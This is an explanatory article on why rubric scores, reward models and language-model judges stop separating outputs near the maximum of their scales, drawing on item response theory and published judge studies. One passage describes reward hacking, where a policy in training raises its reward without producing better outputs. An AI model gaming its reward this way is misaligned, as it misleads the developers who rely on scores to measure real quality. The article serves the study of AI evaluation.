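# How AI grading signals lose resolution when outputs approach the top of the scale, and whether comparison, debate or criticism restores it

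## Rubrics, reward models and judges: how AI outputs are scored

Grading signals are the numbers and verdicts that people or programs give a model's output to rate its quality. Developers use them to pick the best of several answers, train models, compare models and help decide whether a model is fit for release. A program can determine the grade on some tasks, such as coding, where the code either passes its tests or fails them. Much of what people ask of a language model, such as medical advice, a summary or a business plan, has no such check, so a person or another model has to judge the result.

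Most scales in use have a top mark. This hardly matters while models are weak and their outputs are spread along the scale. As outputs improve, more of them score at or near the maximum, and the score no longer distinguishes better work from good work. A score's resolution is the smallest difference in quality it can reliably detect. Saturation is the loss of resolution that occurs when outputs crowd near the top of the scale.

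Several methods are meant to recover the lost differences between outputs. It is easy to confuse whether a method separates two outputs with whether that separation reflects a real difference in quality. A coin toss, for example, always picks one output over the other, but its choice is unrelated to quality.

### A judge with a number

The simplest way to grade an output is to ask a judge to score it, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. The judge may be a person or a language model. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, says language models came into use as judges after the release of GPT-4, and lists their known weaknesses. They tend to favour longer answers and their own answers, and they grade badly on problems they could not solve themselves. Some also give a few scores much more often than others, so that a five-point scale yields mostly threes.

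Model judges are also cheap. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, while the same judgement from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias. A model judge's marks may therefore be consistent but all wrong in the same direction.

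### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, often weighted, against which a judge grades an output. It shows where the output fell short, which a single score such as 8 out of 10 does not. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no items. Early evaluation of language models was mostly holistic. Explicit criteria spread as tasks grew more open-ended and model judges became good enough to apply them.

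Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the formula in its usual form. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, with *k* criteria,

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the response satisfies criterion *j* and 0 if it does not, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of that criterion. The score is the weighted share of satisfied criteria, and with positive weights it runs from 0 to 1. A task with a single right answer is the special case of one criterion.

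In this invented example of the arithmetic, a user writes: "My father is 67 and takes warfarin. He fell this morning and hit his head, and now it aches. Can I give him ibuprofen?" (Warfarin slows blood clotting.) A rubric for the reply might look like this.

| No. | The response... | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends him to an emergency department now | 4 |
| 2 | warns of bleeding inside the skull | 3 |
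| 3 | advises against ibuprofen | 3 |
| 4 | explains that ibuprofen adds to the bleeding risk | 2 |
| 5 | lists danger signs that call for an ambulance | 2 |
| 6 | explains that symptoms may appear only hours later | 2 |
| 7 | names paracetamol as the usual alternative | 1 |
| 8 | tells the user to bring a list of his medicines | 1 |
| 9 | leaves any change to the warfarin to a doctor | 1 |
| 10 | uses plain language | 1 |

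The weights add up to 20. Answer A satisfies everything except criteria 7 and 8 and scores 18/20, or 0.90. Answer B misses only criterion 6 and also scores 0.90. Nine different patterns of passes and failures give 0.90 on this rubric. An answer that meets every criterion but the first still scores 0.80, even though it never sends the man to hospital. Answers C and D satisfy all ten criteria and score 1.00. D also tells the user not to let him drive himself, but the rubric has no criterion for that.

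Criterion 9 is worded positively, so a response earns the point by avoiding a mistake. Gunjal and colleagues word their "pitfall" criteria the same way. A language model writes their rubrics from a reference answer. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, weighted 1.0 if essential, 0.9 if a pitfall, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weighted criteria.

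That second version worked best in their experiments. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on these scores and compared it with the same model trained on 1-to-10 marks given without a rubric. The rubric-trained model did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% better on a multiple-choice science test. The same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the marks in training and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may come from learning to produce answers that this particular judge scores highly. This is much less of a concern for the science test, which has an answer key.

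Rubrics are attractive for training partly because they allow partial credit. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue that grading a response on several weighted criteria gives a model more to learn from than a single pass-or-fail verdict. But a yes-or-no item doesn't measure how well a response meets it. On the warfarin rubric, a list of two danger signs and a list of eight could earn the same two points. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call binary checklists easy to aggregate but coarse, and see criteria with several described levels as a middle ground.

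### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model turns a prompt and a response into a number that serves as a training signal. Developers commonly build one by giving a language model a small output layer that emits a single score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes training reward models on right-or-wrong labels, numerical ratings, and comparisons in which somebody has marked one response as better than another.

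Comparisons are the standard material, and they raise a puzzle: a pile of verdicts of the form "this one is better" contains no scores. The usual way to extract some is the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places it in a line of paired-comparison models that runs from Thurstone in 1927 to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, notes that it was first a tool for matching players in games. The model gives every item *i* a positive strength *p<sub>i</sub>* and sets the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* at

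$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}, \qquad r_i=\ln p_i$$

Suppose judges prefer answer F to answer G three times in four, and G to H two times in three. Then F is three times as strong as G, and G is twice as strong as H, so their relative strengths are 6, 2 and 1. The model predicts that F would beat H in 6 cases out of 7, or about 86%, even though nobody has compared them. With more data, the wins rarely fit this neatly, so the fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable.

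A reward model does the same thing with a neural network instead of a table of strengths. For each pair in the training data, it gives the chosen response *c* a score *r<sub>c</sub>* and the rejected response *d* a score *r<sub>d</sub>*. Training lowers the loss −ln σ(*r<sub>c</sub>* − *r<sub>d</sub>*), which falls as *r<sub>c</sub>* − *r<sub>d</sub>* grows. Here σ is the S-shaped function on the right of the formula above. Once trained, the model can score a new response without comparing it to another.

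Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every *r* leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and two equal scores always give a probability of one half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no built-in maximum, unlike a rubric score. It can still lose resolution among excellent answers if the training comparisons contained few of them, because the model had little chance to learn what distinguishes them.

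The formula also rests on assumptions that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says often fail in practice. Preferences must be transitive (whoever prefers F to G and G to H must prefer F to H), a single number must capture quality, and the verdicts must be independent of each other and of who gave them. Answers A and B above may violate the second assumption. One judge may care more about the missing warning about late symptoms and another about the missing painkiller, so no single pair of strengths describes both judges.

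### One output at a time, or two

Pointwise scoring, such as the warfarin rubric or a mark out of ten, grades each output alone on an absolute scale. In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. A reward model combines the two methods, since it usually learns from pairs and then scores outputs one at a time.

Pointwise scoring is convenient because ten answers need only ten gradings, the scores can be compared with those of next month's answers, and any two scores can be turned into a pairwise verdict by picking the higher one. When two scores are equal, as with C and D, they don't show which answer is better. A judge who sees C and D side by side may notice the line about driving and prefer D. But comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 judgments, and a preference for D doesn't show whether either answer is good.

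The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. Lambert reproduces a widely used judging prompt that lets the judge choose the first answer, the second, or a tie. Without the tie option, the judge has to pick a winner even between two identical texts, on some basis other than quality. Wolfe's list of known biases includes position bias, where a judge may favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The common precaution is to swap the order and ask again.

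### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward. The model in training, called the policy, writes one or more responses to a prompt, a judge or reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. Lambert describes the adjustment as the product of the direction that would make a response more likely and a number for how good the response was. That number is usually the advantage, which is how far the reward is above or below an average. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Most recipes subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from its starting point. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt. If all 16 get the same score, each has an advantage of zero, and the scores contribute nothing to the adjustment.

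A score is especially likely to mislead when it is used for training, because training changes the policy in whatever way raises the score. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a reward is nearly always an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want. A policy may therefore get a higher reward without producing better outputs, a problem known as reward hacking.

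The same scores can also be used to select answers without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Developers filter training data in a similar way, keeping only the examples that score well. When several outputs tie for the top score, both procedures can only choose among them by chance.

Developers compare whole models by their benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, and a model's score is its average over the set, whether each task is pass-or-fail or has its own rubric. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that such scores guide deployment decisions and inform policy and regulation. But if a developer is deciding whether to release a new model, and both it and last year's model get full marks on a safety test,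 the test cannot show whether the new one is safer.

### Saturation and mastery

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are also near the benchmark's ceiling, which the study estimates from the best result so far. If the scores are that close together but not near the ceiling, they call it stagnation, and a better model may still pull ahead. Saturation is also different from reaching the human level, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

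Whether a benchmark saturates therefore depends on the model being tested, as *SimGuide* (2026) shows on a small scale. The study compared ways of giving an AI agent information about its user, and ran the same five contrasts with three models. The benchmark detected a difference in all five contrasts with Llama 3.3 70B, in three with GPT-4o, and in two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under four of the six conditions, Claude had a perfect score on most of the tasks. The undetected contrasts were mostly the smallest ones with the strongest models, as one would expect if scores were too close to the maximum to show a difference.

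A full score can also mean that the model has learned the task. Akhtar and colleagues argue that when a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, scores that converge near the ceiling may reflect genuine mastery, in which case there is nothing to fix. For example, two programs that correctly multiply every pair of three-digit numbers get the same score because they are equally good at it.

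For open-ended work that interpretation is harder to defend, because the criteria cover only part of what makes an answer good. Zhang and colleagues warn that under a rubric an excellent response and a merely great one "can easily end up in a tie". Answers C and D are such a pair. Both score 1.00, just as they would if they were equally good. Determining whether tied answers are equally good takes evidence from outside the score, such as answers to a harder question, a closer reading, or what happened to the patient.

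## Why a bounded score stops separating outputs near its maximum

Ties like the one between answers C and D become more common as answers improve, even if the judge makes no mistakes, because further improvement can add very little to the score of an answer that already satisfies nearly every criterion. Exam designers met this problem long before AI developers did, and their standard model of a test shows how much resolution is lost.

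### A curve for each criterion

Item response theory is a family of statistical models of how people answer test questions. In *Item Response Theory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) credit Rasch, along with Lord and Novick, with laying its foundations in the 1960s. Analysts of international school tests such as PISA now rely on it. The theory assumes that each person has an ability that can't be observed directly but determines their chance of answering each question correctly.

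Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, carry the idea over to rubrics in order to build a training reward. An output takes the place of the person, and a criterion takes the place of the question. The ability becomes latent quality, the unobserved quality that the score stands for. In the two-parameter logistic model, the chance *p* that an output of quality θ passes a criterion is

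$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The difficulty *b* is the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply that chance rises around that point. When *a* = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the criterion treated as the output's opponent.

An output of quality 0 passes a criterion with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 half the time. Raising the quality one unit at a time lifts the chance to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so four equal steps in quality add 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points. A rubric's expected score is an average of such curves, so it flattens too once every criterion is easy for the outputs. A 1950 Educational Testing Service report, *Properties of Test Scores Expressed as Functions of the Item Parameters*, concluded that the relation between ability and expected test score is never a straight line.

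### How much a verdict reveals about quality

Baker and Kim (2017), in *The Information Function*, give the statistician R. A. Fisher's definition of information: one divided by the variance with which one can estimate a quantity. For a single criterion, the calculation takes two ingredients. A pass-or-fail verdict has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The slope of the curve, which is how much *p* changes per unit of quality, is *ap*(1 − *p*). Dividing an error in the pass rate by the slope turns it into an error in quality, so the variance has to be divided by the slope squared:

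$$\frac{p(1-p)}{[a\,p(1-p)]^2}=\frac{1}{a^2p(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad I=a^2p(1-p)$$

| Chance of passing, *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | Criteria needed to match ten at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 253 |

The last column assumes that the criteria are independent and discriminate equally well, so their information adds up. The standard error of the quality estimate is one divided by the square root of the total (Partchev, 2004, *A visual guide to item response theory*). For ten criteria with *a* = 1, the standard error is about 0.6 units when the output passes half of them, 1.5 when it passes 95%, and 3.2 when it passes 99%.

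One criterion that strong answers pass half the time is therefore worth about five that they pass 95% of the time, or 25 that they pass 99% of the time. Sharper criteria also help, because *a* is squared, but a criterion with a 95% pass rate would need to discriminate 2.3 times as sharply to match one with a 50% pass rate.

### Noise shrinks near the top as well

Scores near the maximum are less noisy than scores in the middle of the scale. If ten equally weighted criteria each have a 50% pass rate, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. At 95% the figure is 7 points, and at 99% it is 3. *Standard Errors and Reliabilities*, a question-and-answer note on educational testing, explains that at the limit, a perfect raw score has a standard error of zero, while the estimate of the ability behind it has an infinite one.

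Resolution falls because the signal shrinks faster than the noise. With *a* = 1, a gain of 0.1 units in quality adds 2.5 points to the expected score at a 50% pass rate, 0.5 points at 95% and 0.1 points at 99%. As the pass rate rises from 50% to 95%, the signal falls by a factor of 5.3, while the noise falls by a factor of only 2.3.

A perfect score puts only a lower limit on quality. An output that passes each criterion 74% of the time still gets ten out of ten about once in twenty tries. Partchev shows that the usual estimation method fails for a perfect score, because raising the ability always makes a full set of passes more likely, so the best-fitting ability is infinite.

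The noise also stops shrinking if the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails one satisfied criterion in twenty, for example, scores level off at about 95%, where they still vary considerably by chance. For an answer that truly satisfies 98% of its criteria, this error rate alone removes 72% of the information that a perfect judge would provide.

### Two good answers and ten criteria

Suppose two answers are graded on ten equally weighted, independent criteria. The weaker answer has a 95% chance of meeting each one, and the better answer has a 98% chance. The chance of full marks is then 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, for the weaker answer and 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, for the better one. Both get full marks 49% of the time, and including ties at lower scores, they tie 54% of the time. The first row of the table gives the full result (its figures add up to 99 because of rounding).

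| Pass rates | Tie | Better answer scores higher | Weaker answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 98% | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| 38% and 62% (same gap in quality) | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 48.5% and 51.5% (same gap in pass rate) | 17% | 47% | 36% |

The two answers in the second row are as far apart in quality as those in the first, but the criteria are harder, so their pass rates fall on either side of 50%. The better answer scores higher 80% of the time instead of 34%. If developers break ties with a coin toss, they pick the better answer 85% of the time with the harder criteria and 61% with the easy ones.

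The last row instead keeps the three-point gap in pass rate but places it in the middle of the scale. There, three points correspond to only about an eighth as much difference in quality as they do near the top, and the rubric picks the better answer barely more often than the weaker one. A three-point lead therefore indicates a larger difference in quality near the top, but even a large difference there produces only a small lead.

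These figures assume independent criteria, meaning that among answers of equal quality, passing one criterion says nothing about passing another. Real criteria often overlap. On the warfarin rubric, a reply that warns of bleeding inside the skull will usually also send the man to an emergency department. If every pair of *K* criteria has correlation ρ at a given quality, the variance of the number passed is

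$$K\,p(1-p)\,[1+(K-1)\rho]$$

and the total carries only as much information as *K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] independent criteria. With ρ = 0.3, ten criteria are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of further criteria with the same overlap can bring that above 3.3. In the extreme case where an answer passes all ten together or fails all ten together, the answers with pass rates of 95% and 98% tie 93% of the time. The better one wins 5% of the time.

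Yazdani and colleagues checked how far the criteria in real rubrics depart from independence. A single quality estimate per response explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and the rest was concentrated in pairs with similar wording. So treating criteria as independent is a fair approximation for most pairs, but not for near-duplicates.

In the same study, about 6% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied on a medical dataset and 21% on a science dataset. Both figures are well below 54%, but the models were also well below the maximum score. Before training, the main model earned 63% of the available points on the medical dataset and 71% on the science dataset. Even so, 52% to 80% of the criteria, depending on the model and dataset, did not separate the responses in a group, because all of them passed or all of them failed.

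### Ceiling effects in tests of people

Psychometricians, who study psychological and educational measurement, call a pile-up of maximum scores a ceiling effect. *The Harris hip score*, a systematic review of a scale that surgeons use to rate patients' hips, attributes ceiling effects to tests having too few difficult items. A patient who reaches the maximum may keep improving, but the score cannot rise. The review uses 15% as the largest acceptable share of patients at the maximum. This limit is a convention, and a scale can lose most of its resolution among its best scorers before 15% of patients reach the maximum.

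An exercise in Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* uses a test with eight easy questions and two hard ones to show how a ceiling arises. The expected score climbs steeply between abilities of −3 and −1, then nearly flattens as it approaches the maximum, so the test separates weak examinees well but strong ones badly. A rubric whose criteria target the mistakes of last year's models produces a score curve with the same shape.

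A test that covers more areas can leave fewer scores at the maximum. *Validity and reliability of the pediatric quality of life inventory™ 4.0* covers a questionnaire about children treated for burns. Depending on the version of the form, 28% to 55% of respondents had the maximum score for social functioning, but at most 10% had the maximum total, because that requires full marks in every area of life the questionnaire measures.

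There is also a partial statistical remedy. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* models well-being as a continuous quantity that a capped questionnaire measures imperfectly, and examines the Tobit model, which treats a maximum score as "at least this good". The Tobit model can correct a group's estimated average if its assumptions about the distribution of well-being hold. It cannot rank two patients who both have the maximum score, so it would not help a developer choose between two answers with full marks.

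Asking more questions doesn't guarantee higher resolution either. In *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items*, trainee science teachers in Indonesia answered 22 questions about their satisfaction with their courses. On average, about half gave the top mark, and the means and standard deviations imply that nearly all the others gave the mark just below it. The trainees may really have been that satisfied, or the scale may have had no room for finer opinions, but the scores would cluster near the top either way.

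### Four causes of a tie

When two AI outputs get the same score, there are four possible causes, and each has its own test.

| Cause | Test | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The scale is too coarse | Grade the same criteria on a finer scale | Finer scale, more criteria, pairwise comparison |
| The rubric omits the distinguishing quality | Add a criterion for it and grade again | New criterion; pairwise comparison or a critic, if either brings the quality to the judge's notice |
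| The judge cannot see the difference | Give the same rubric to a stronger judge | Stronger judge; a critic or debate, if the judge can check the points they raise |
| The outputs are equally good | Repeat the judgement many times with the best judge available | Nothing, since the tie is correct |

A list of two danger signs ties with a list of eight on the warfarin rubric because the scale is too coarse. A developer can test this by asking the same judge to mark the criterion from 0 to 4. If the longer list scores higher each time, the judge could already tell the lists apart, but the yes-or-no format didn't record the difference. Most of the ties between the answers with 95% and 98% pass rates also come from the coarse scale, because ten criteria allow only eleven different scores.

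Answers C and D tie because the rubric omits D's advice about driving. A finer marking scale would not separate them, since both deserve full marks on all ten criteria, but a new criterion about driving would. However, almost any two texts differ on some criterion, such as the number of commas. A new criterion is evidence of an omission only if people who know the subject agree that it matters without having seen which answer it favours.

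A judge may give two outputs the same score because it misses a difference between them. Suppose a long contract requires 60 days' notice, and one of two summaries gives 30 days. The rubric has a criterion for correct notice terms, but the judge skims the contract and passes both summaries. Neither a finer scale nor a new criterion about style would reveal the mistake. A lawyer would find it, and so might a critic, a model that looks for faults and points the judge to the right clause. Pairwise comparison could help by accident, because a judge that reads the summaries side by side may notice that the numbers differ and go back to the contract. If it doesn't go back, it has to guess which number is right.

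A weak judge can also separate outputs at random. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, split the variation in a criterion's verdicts into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v)=\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]$$

Here *v* is a single verdict and *q* is the probability that the judge passes a given response. The first term on the right measures stable differences between responses, and the second measures the judge's own inconsistency. With one verdict per response, we can estimate only their sum, so we can't tell a real difference from chance. With several verdicts per response, we can estimate the two terms separately. When Yin and colleagues did this during training on HealthBench, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal.

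A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so repeating a grading shows whether a difference is reproducible, but not whether it is a difference in quality. When the same team made its judge more consistent by removing the randomness from its text generation, the judge's agreement with human experts was more than 15% lower than that of a judge that kept the randomness and reasoned at length.

Two replies that differ only in writing "1 p.m." or "13:00" are equally good for most purposes. A judge that compares them many times, with the order swapped half the time, should pick each about equally often. An 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference requires about 200 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level. A judge that cannot see a real difference will also split its choices evenly, so an even split is weaker evidence of equal quality when the judge is less competent.

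On matters of taste, an even split may come from disagreement rather than indifference. Half the readers of two poems may strongly prefer one and half the other. Asking each reader again would reveal this, because each would answer consistently while the group stayed divided. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls the part of a task that depends on such preferences its subjective gap, and argues that no extra context can close it. To illustrate, Majumdar applies a saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues to published benchmarks and finds that on most writing benchmarks the leading models' scores have converged well below the maximum. Divided tastes could explain this pattern, but so could judges that wrongly fail good work.

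## How language-model judges crowd their scores at the top

The tie calculations so far assumed a rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria. A judge that gives each output a single mark, such as a number from 1 to 10, also loses resolution, but because it uses only a few of the numbers on the scale. When the outputs are competent, those numbers are often close to the maximum.

### High marks for better and worse answers alike

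Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models grade pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair. The judges saw one response at a time, without a reference answer, and scored it from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. The preferred responses nearly always got high scores, often above 8 out of 10, but some of the strongest judges also gave the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. In the researchers' explanation, most responses look strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

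The study reports two kinds of agreement with GPT-4. Strict agreement counts a pair only if the preferred response scored higher. Lenient agreement also counts ties, so the difference between the two is the tie rate. With Llama 70B as the judge on the five-point scale, strict agreement was 50.1% and lenient agreement 92.6%, so 42.5% of the pairs tied. In the remaining 7.4%, the judge scored the rejected response higher.

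The table shows the same breakdown, calculated for both scales. The last column adds half the ties to the strict figure to give the agreement expected if a coin toss settled every tie.

| Judge and scale | Agrees with GPT-4 | Tie | Disagrees | Agrees after coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
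| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |
| Average of 12 judges, 1–5 | 33.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% | 60.4% |
| Average of 12 judges, 1–10 | 43.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% | 61.0% |

Doubling the number of marks cut the average tie rate by a third, but agreement with ties broken by coin toss rose by less than one point. Llama 70B put most of the newly separated pairs in the same order as GPT-4. InternLM did so for only about half of them, so noise in its marks decided the order instead of the coin toss. Marks were noisy in general. When judges graded the same response ten times, even the most consistent ones gave their most common mark only 70–80% of the time.

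### Favourite numbers

A judge may also keep using the same few numbers whatever scale it is given. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested this with thirteen scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 1000, −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5-mini wrote responses to six benchmarks, then graded them on every scale using the same criteria. The researchers converted all the marks to a range of 0 to 100, so a consistent judge would have given each response about the same converted mark on every scale.

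Fourteen percent of the converted marks differed from the 0-to-5 marks by more than 10 points, and 6% by more than 20. Marks differed more often on tasks that call for judgement, such as writing, than on tasks with a checkable answer. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave full marks in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations, so two evaluations picked at random would both have full marks 62% of the time.

The endpoints of the scale mattered more than its width. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16% of the marks differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0-to-100 scale. On an equally wide scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 82% did. There the judge most often gave the round number 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100, instead of the maximum, 7.2. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 caused little trouble because its maximum is close to 2.0.

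Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to any fully correct or excellent response reduced these shifts. On the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, the share of coding marks that moved by more than 10 points fell from 94% to 29%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. The instruction makes marks more consistent across scales, but it doesn't add resolution. With it, 66% of the coding responses got the maximum, compared with 11% when the prompt only listed the permitted marks.

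Kim and colleagues also ran seventeen judges on science and mathematics questions with known answers, comparing the 0-to-5 scale with the 0.74-to-1.48 scale. Stronger judges generally gave steadier marks. Only 13% of GPT-5.4's marks moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99% for Llama 3.1 8B. But a judge with unstable marks can still rank answers well. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one, with ties counting half. Llama 3.1 70B had an AUC of 89% even though 94% of its marks moved that much, because a shift that affects all answers alike doesn't change their order.

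### Research mathematics: crowded scores and spread-out scores

For *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 70 research-level problems from university mathematicians. Each problem came with ten solutions, one by an expert and nine by language models, and five of the ten were correct. Four models graded every solution 64 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Their instructions reserved 10 for a complete and rigorous solution and 1 or 2 for a largely incorrect one.

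GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used most of the scale. The two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, put most of their scores near 10, even though half the solutions were wrong. They either missed the errors or gave them too little weight.

However, the judges with widely spread scores were not much better at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones. GPT-OSS-120B had an AUC of 71.4% and GPT-OSS-20B 69.0%, while the larger Qwen3 model had 69.5% despite its crowded scores. A wide spread of scores is therefore weak evidence of high resolution. The crowding may have mattered more for picking a single winner. The larger Qwen3 judge's top-ranked solution was correct 63% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-OSS-20B, though other differences between the models could explain the gap.

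### Judging a solution by what follows from it

Son and colleagues propose an alternative called Consequence-Based Utility, which tests whether a solution helps a model solve a related problem.

1. The mathematician who wrote the problem adds one or two variants that rely on the same idea and have known answers.
2. A model receives the original problem, one candidate solution and one variant, and tries to solve the variant.
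3. A program checks the model's final answer.
4. After many attempts, the share of correct answers becomes the candidate's score.

With *n* variants and *T* attempts at each, the score of candidate *C* is

$$U(C)=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_{it}$$

where *v<sub>it</sub>* is 1 if attempt *t* at variant *i* gives the right answer and 0 otherwise.

One of the problems asks for a number associated with the symmetry group D<sub>8</sub>. The right answer is 11,504, the number of certain subsets of the group called left cells. One wrong solution correctly explains that the answer is the number of left cells, but then counts a different kind of object and gets 170. A variant asks for the corresponding number for the group E<sub>7</sub>. A model that copies the wrong solution will miscount there too, even if the solution looks convincing to a judge.

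With GPT-OSS-120B, the method raised the AUC from 71.4% to 79.6%, and the top-ranked solution was correct 76.3% of the time, up from 67.2%. With GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC rose from 69.0% to 79.2%. Extra computation doesn't explain the gains, because both methods used 64 runs of similar length. With the larger Qwen3 model, the AUC rose only two points, and the top five included fewer of the correct solutions than under direct judging.

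Part of the improvement came from scoring the experts' own solutions, which were often terse, more accurately. As a direct judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of the problems, compared with 83% under the new method. The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions that scored above average when GPT-OSS-120B judged them directly but below average under the new method. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 69% contained invalid reasoning (many had both faults).

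This method can also crowd scores at the top. If the variant is too easy, the model solves it whichever solution it has been shown, so all the candidates score close to 1. If it's too hard, they all score close to 0. A stronger model therefore needs harder variants. On a set of easier, competition-level problems, GPT-OSS-20B picked a correct solution 94% of the time as a direct judge, but only 86% with the new method. The method also requires a related problem with a checkable answer, and it's hard to see what that would be for a poem or a summary.

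### Finer readings of the same judge

Before a language model prints a mark, it computes a probability for every mark it could print. Taking only the most likely one throws the rest away. Suppose a judge reads two replies and arrives at these probabilities:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely mark | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 10% | 60% | 30% | 8 | 8.2 |
| Second reply | 30% | 60% | 10% | 8 | 7.8 |

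The most likely marks tie, but the averages don't. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of mark *k*, the average is

$$\bar{s}=\sum_k k\,p(k)$$

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's most likely mark with the average of its possible marks, weighted by probability, on pairs of responses where the better one was known. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded from 1 to 9, its most likely marks tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark, and on those pairs the average was higher for the better response 72% of the time. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about quality that its printed marks left out.

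A longer scale did not recover that information. When GPT-4o graded from 1 to 99 instead, its most likely marks tied on 20% of the pairs, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. This could be because the judge keeps choosing a few numbers, such as 85 and 90, and so makes little use of the extra marks. The averages were still well above that on the longer scale, at 86.7% accuracy.

Asking for a short explanation before the mark concentrated the probabilities, so the average carried less information. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 79.3% accurate without the explanation and 72.7% accurate with it. These were brief explanations from 2024 models, so judges that reason at length may behave differently.

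Girrbach and colleagues tested the same averaging method along with two others. The first scores a response by the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The second uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the judge's activations, which are the numbers the judge computes internally while processing the text. The table gives the average accuracy over ten sets of response pairs. The researchers broke ties between printed marks at random.

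| Judge | Printed mark, 1–10 | Average mark | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |

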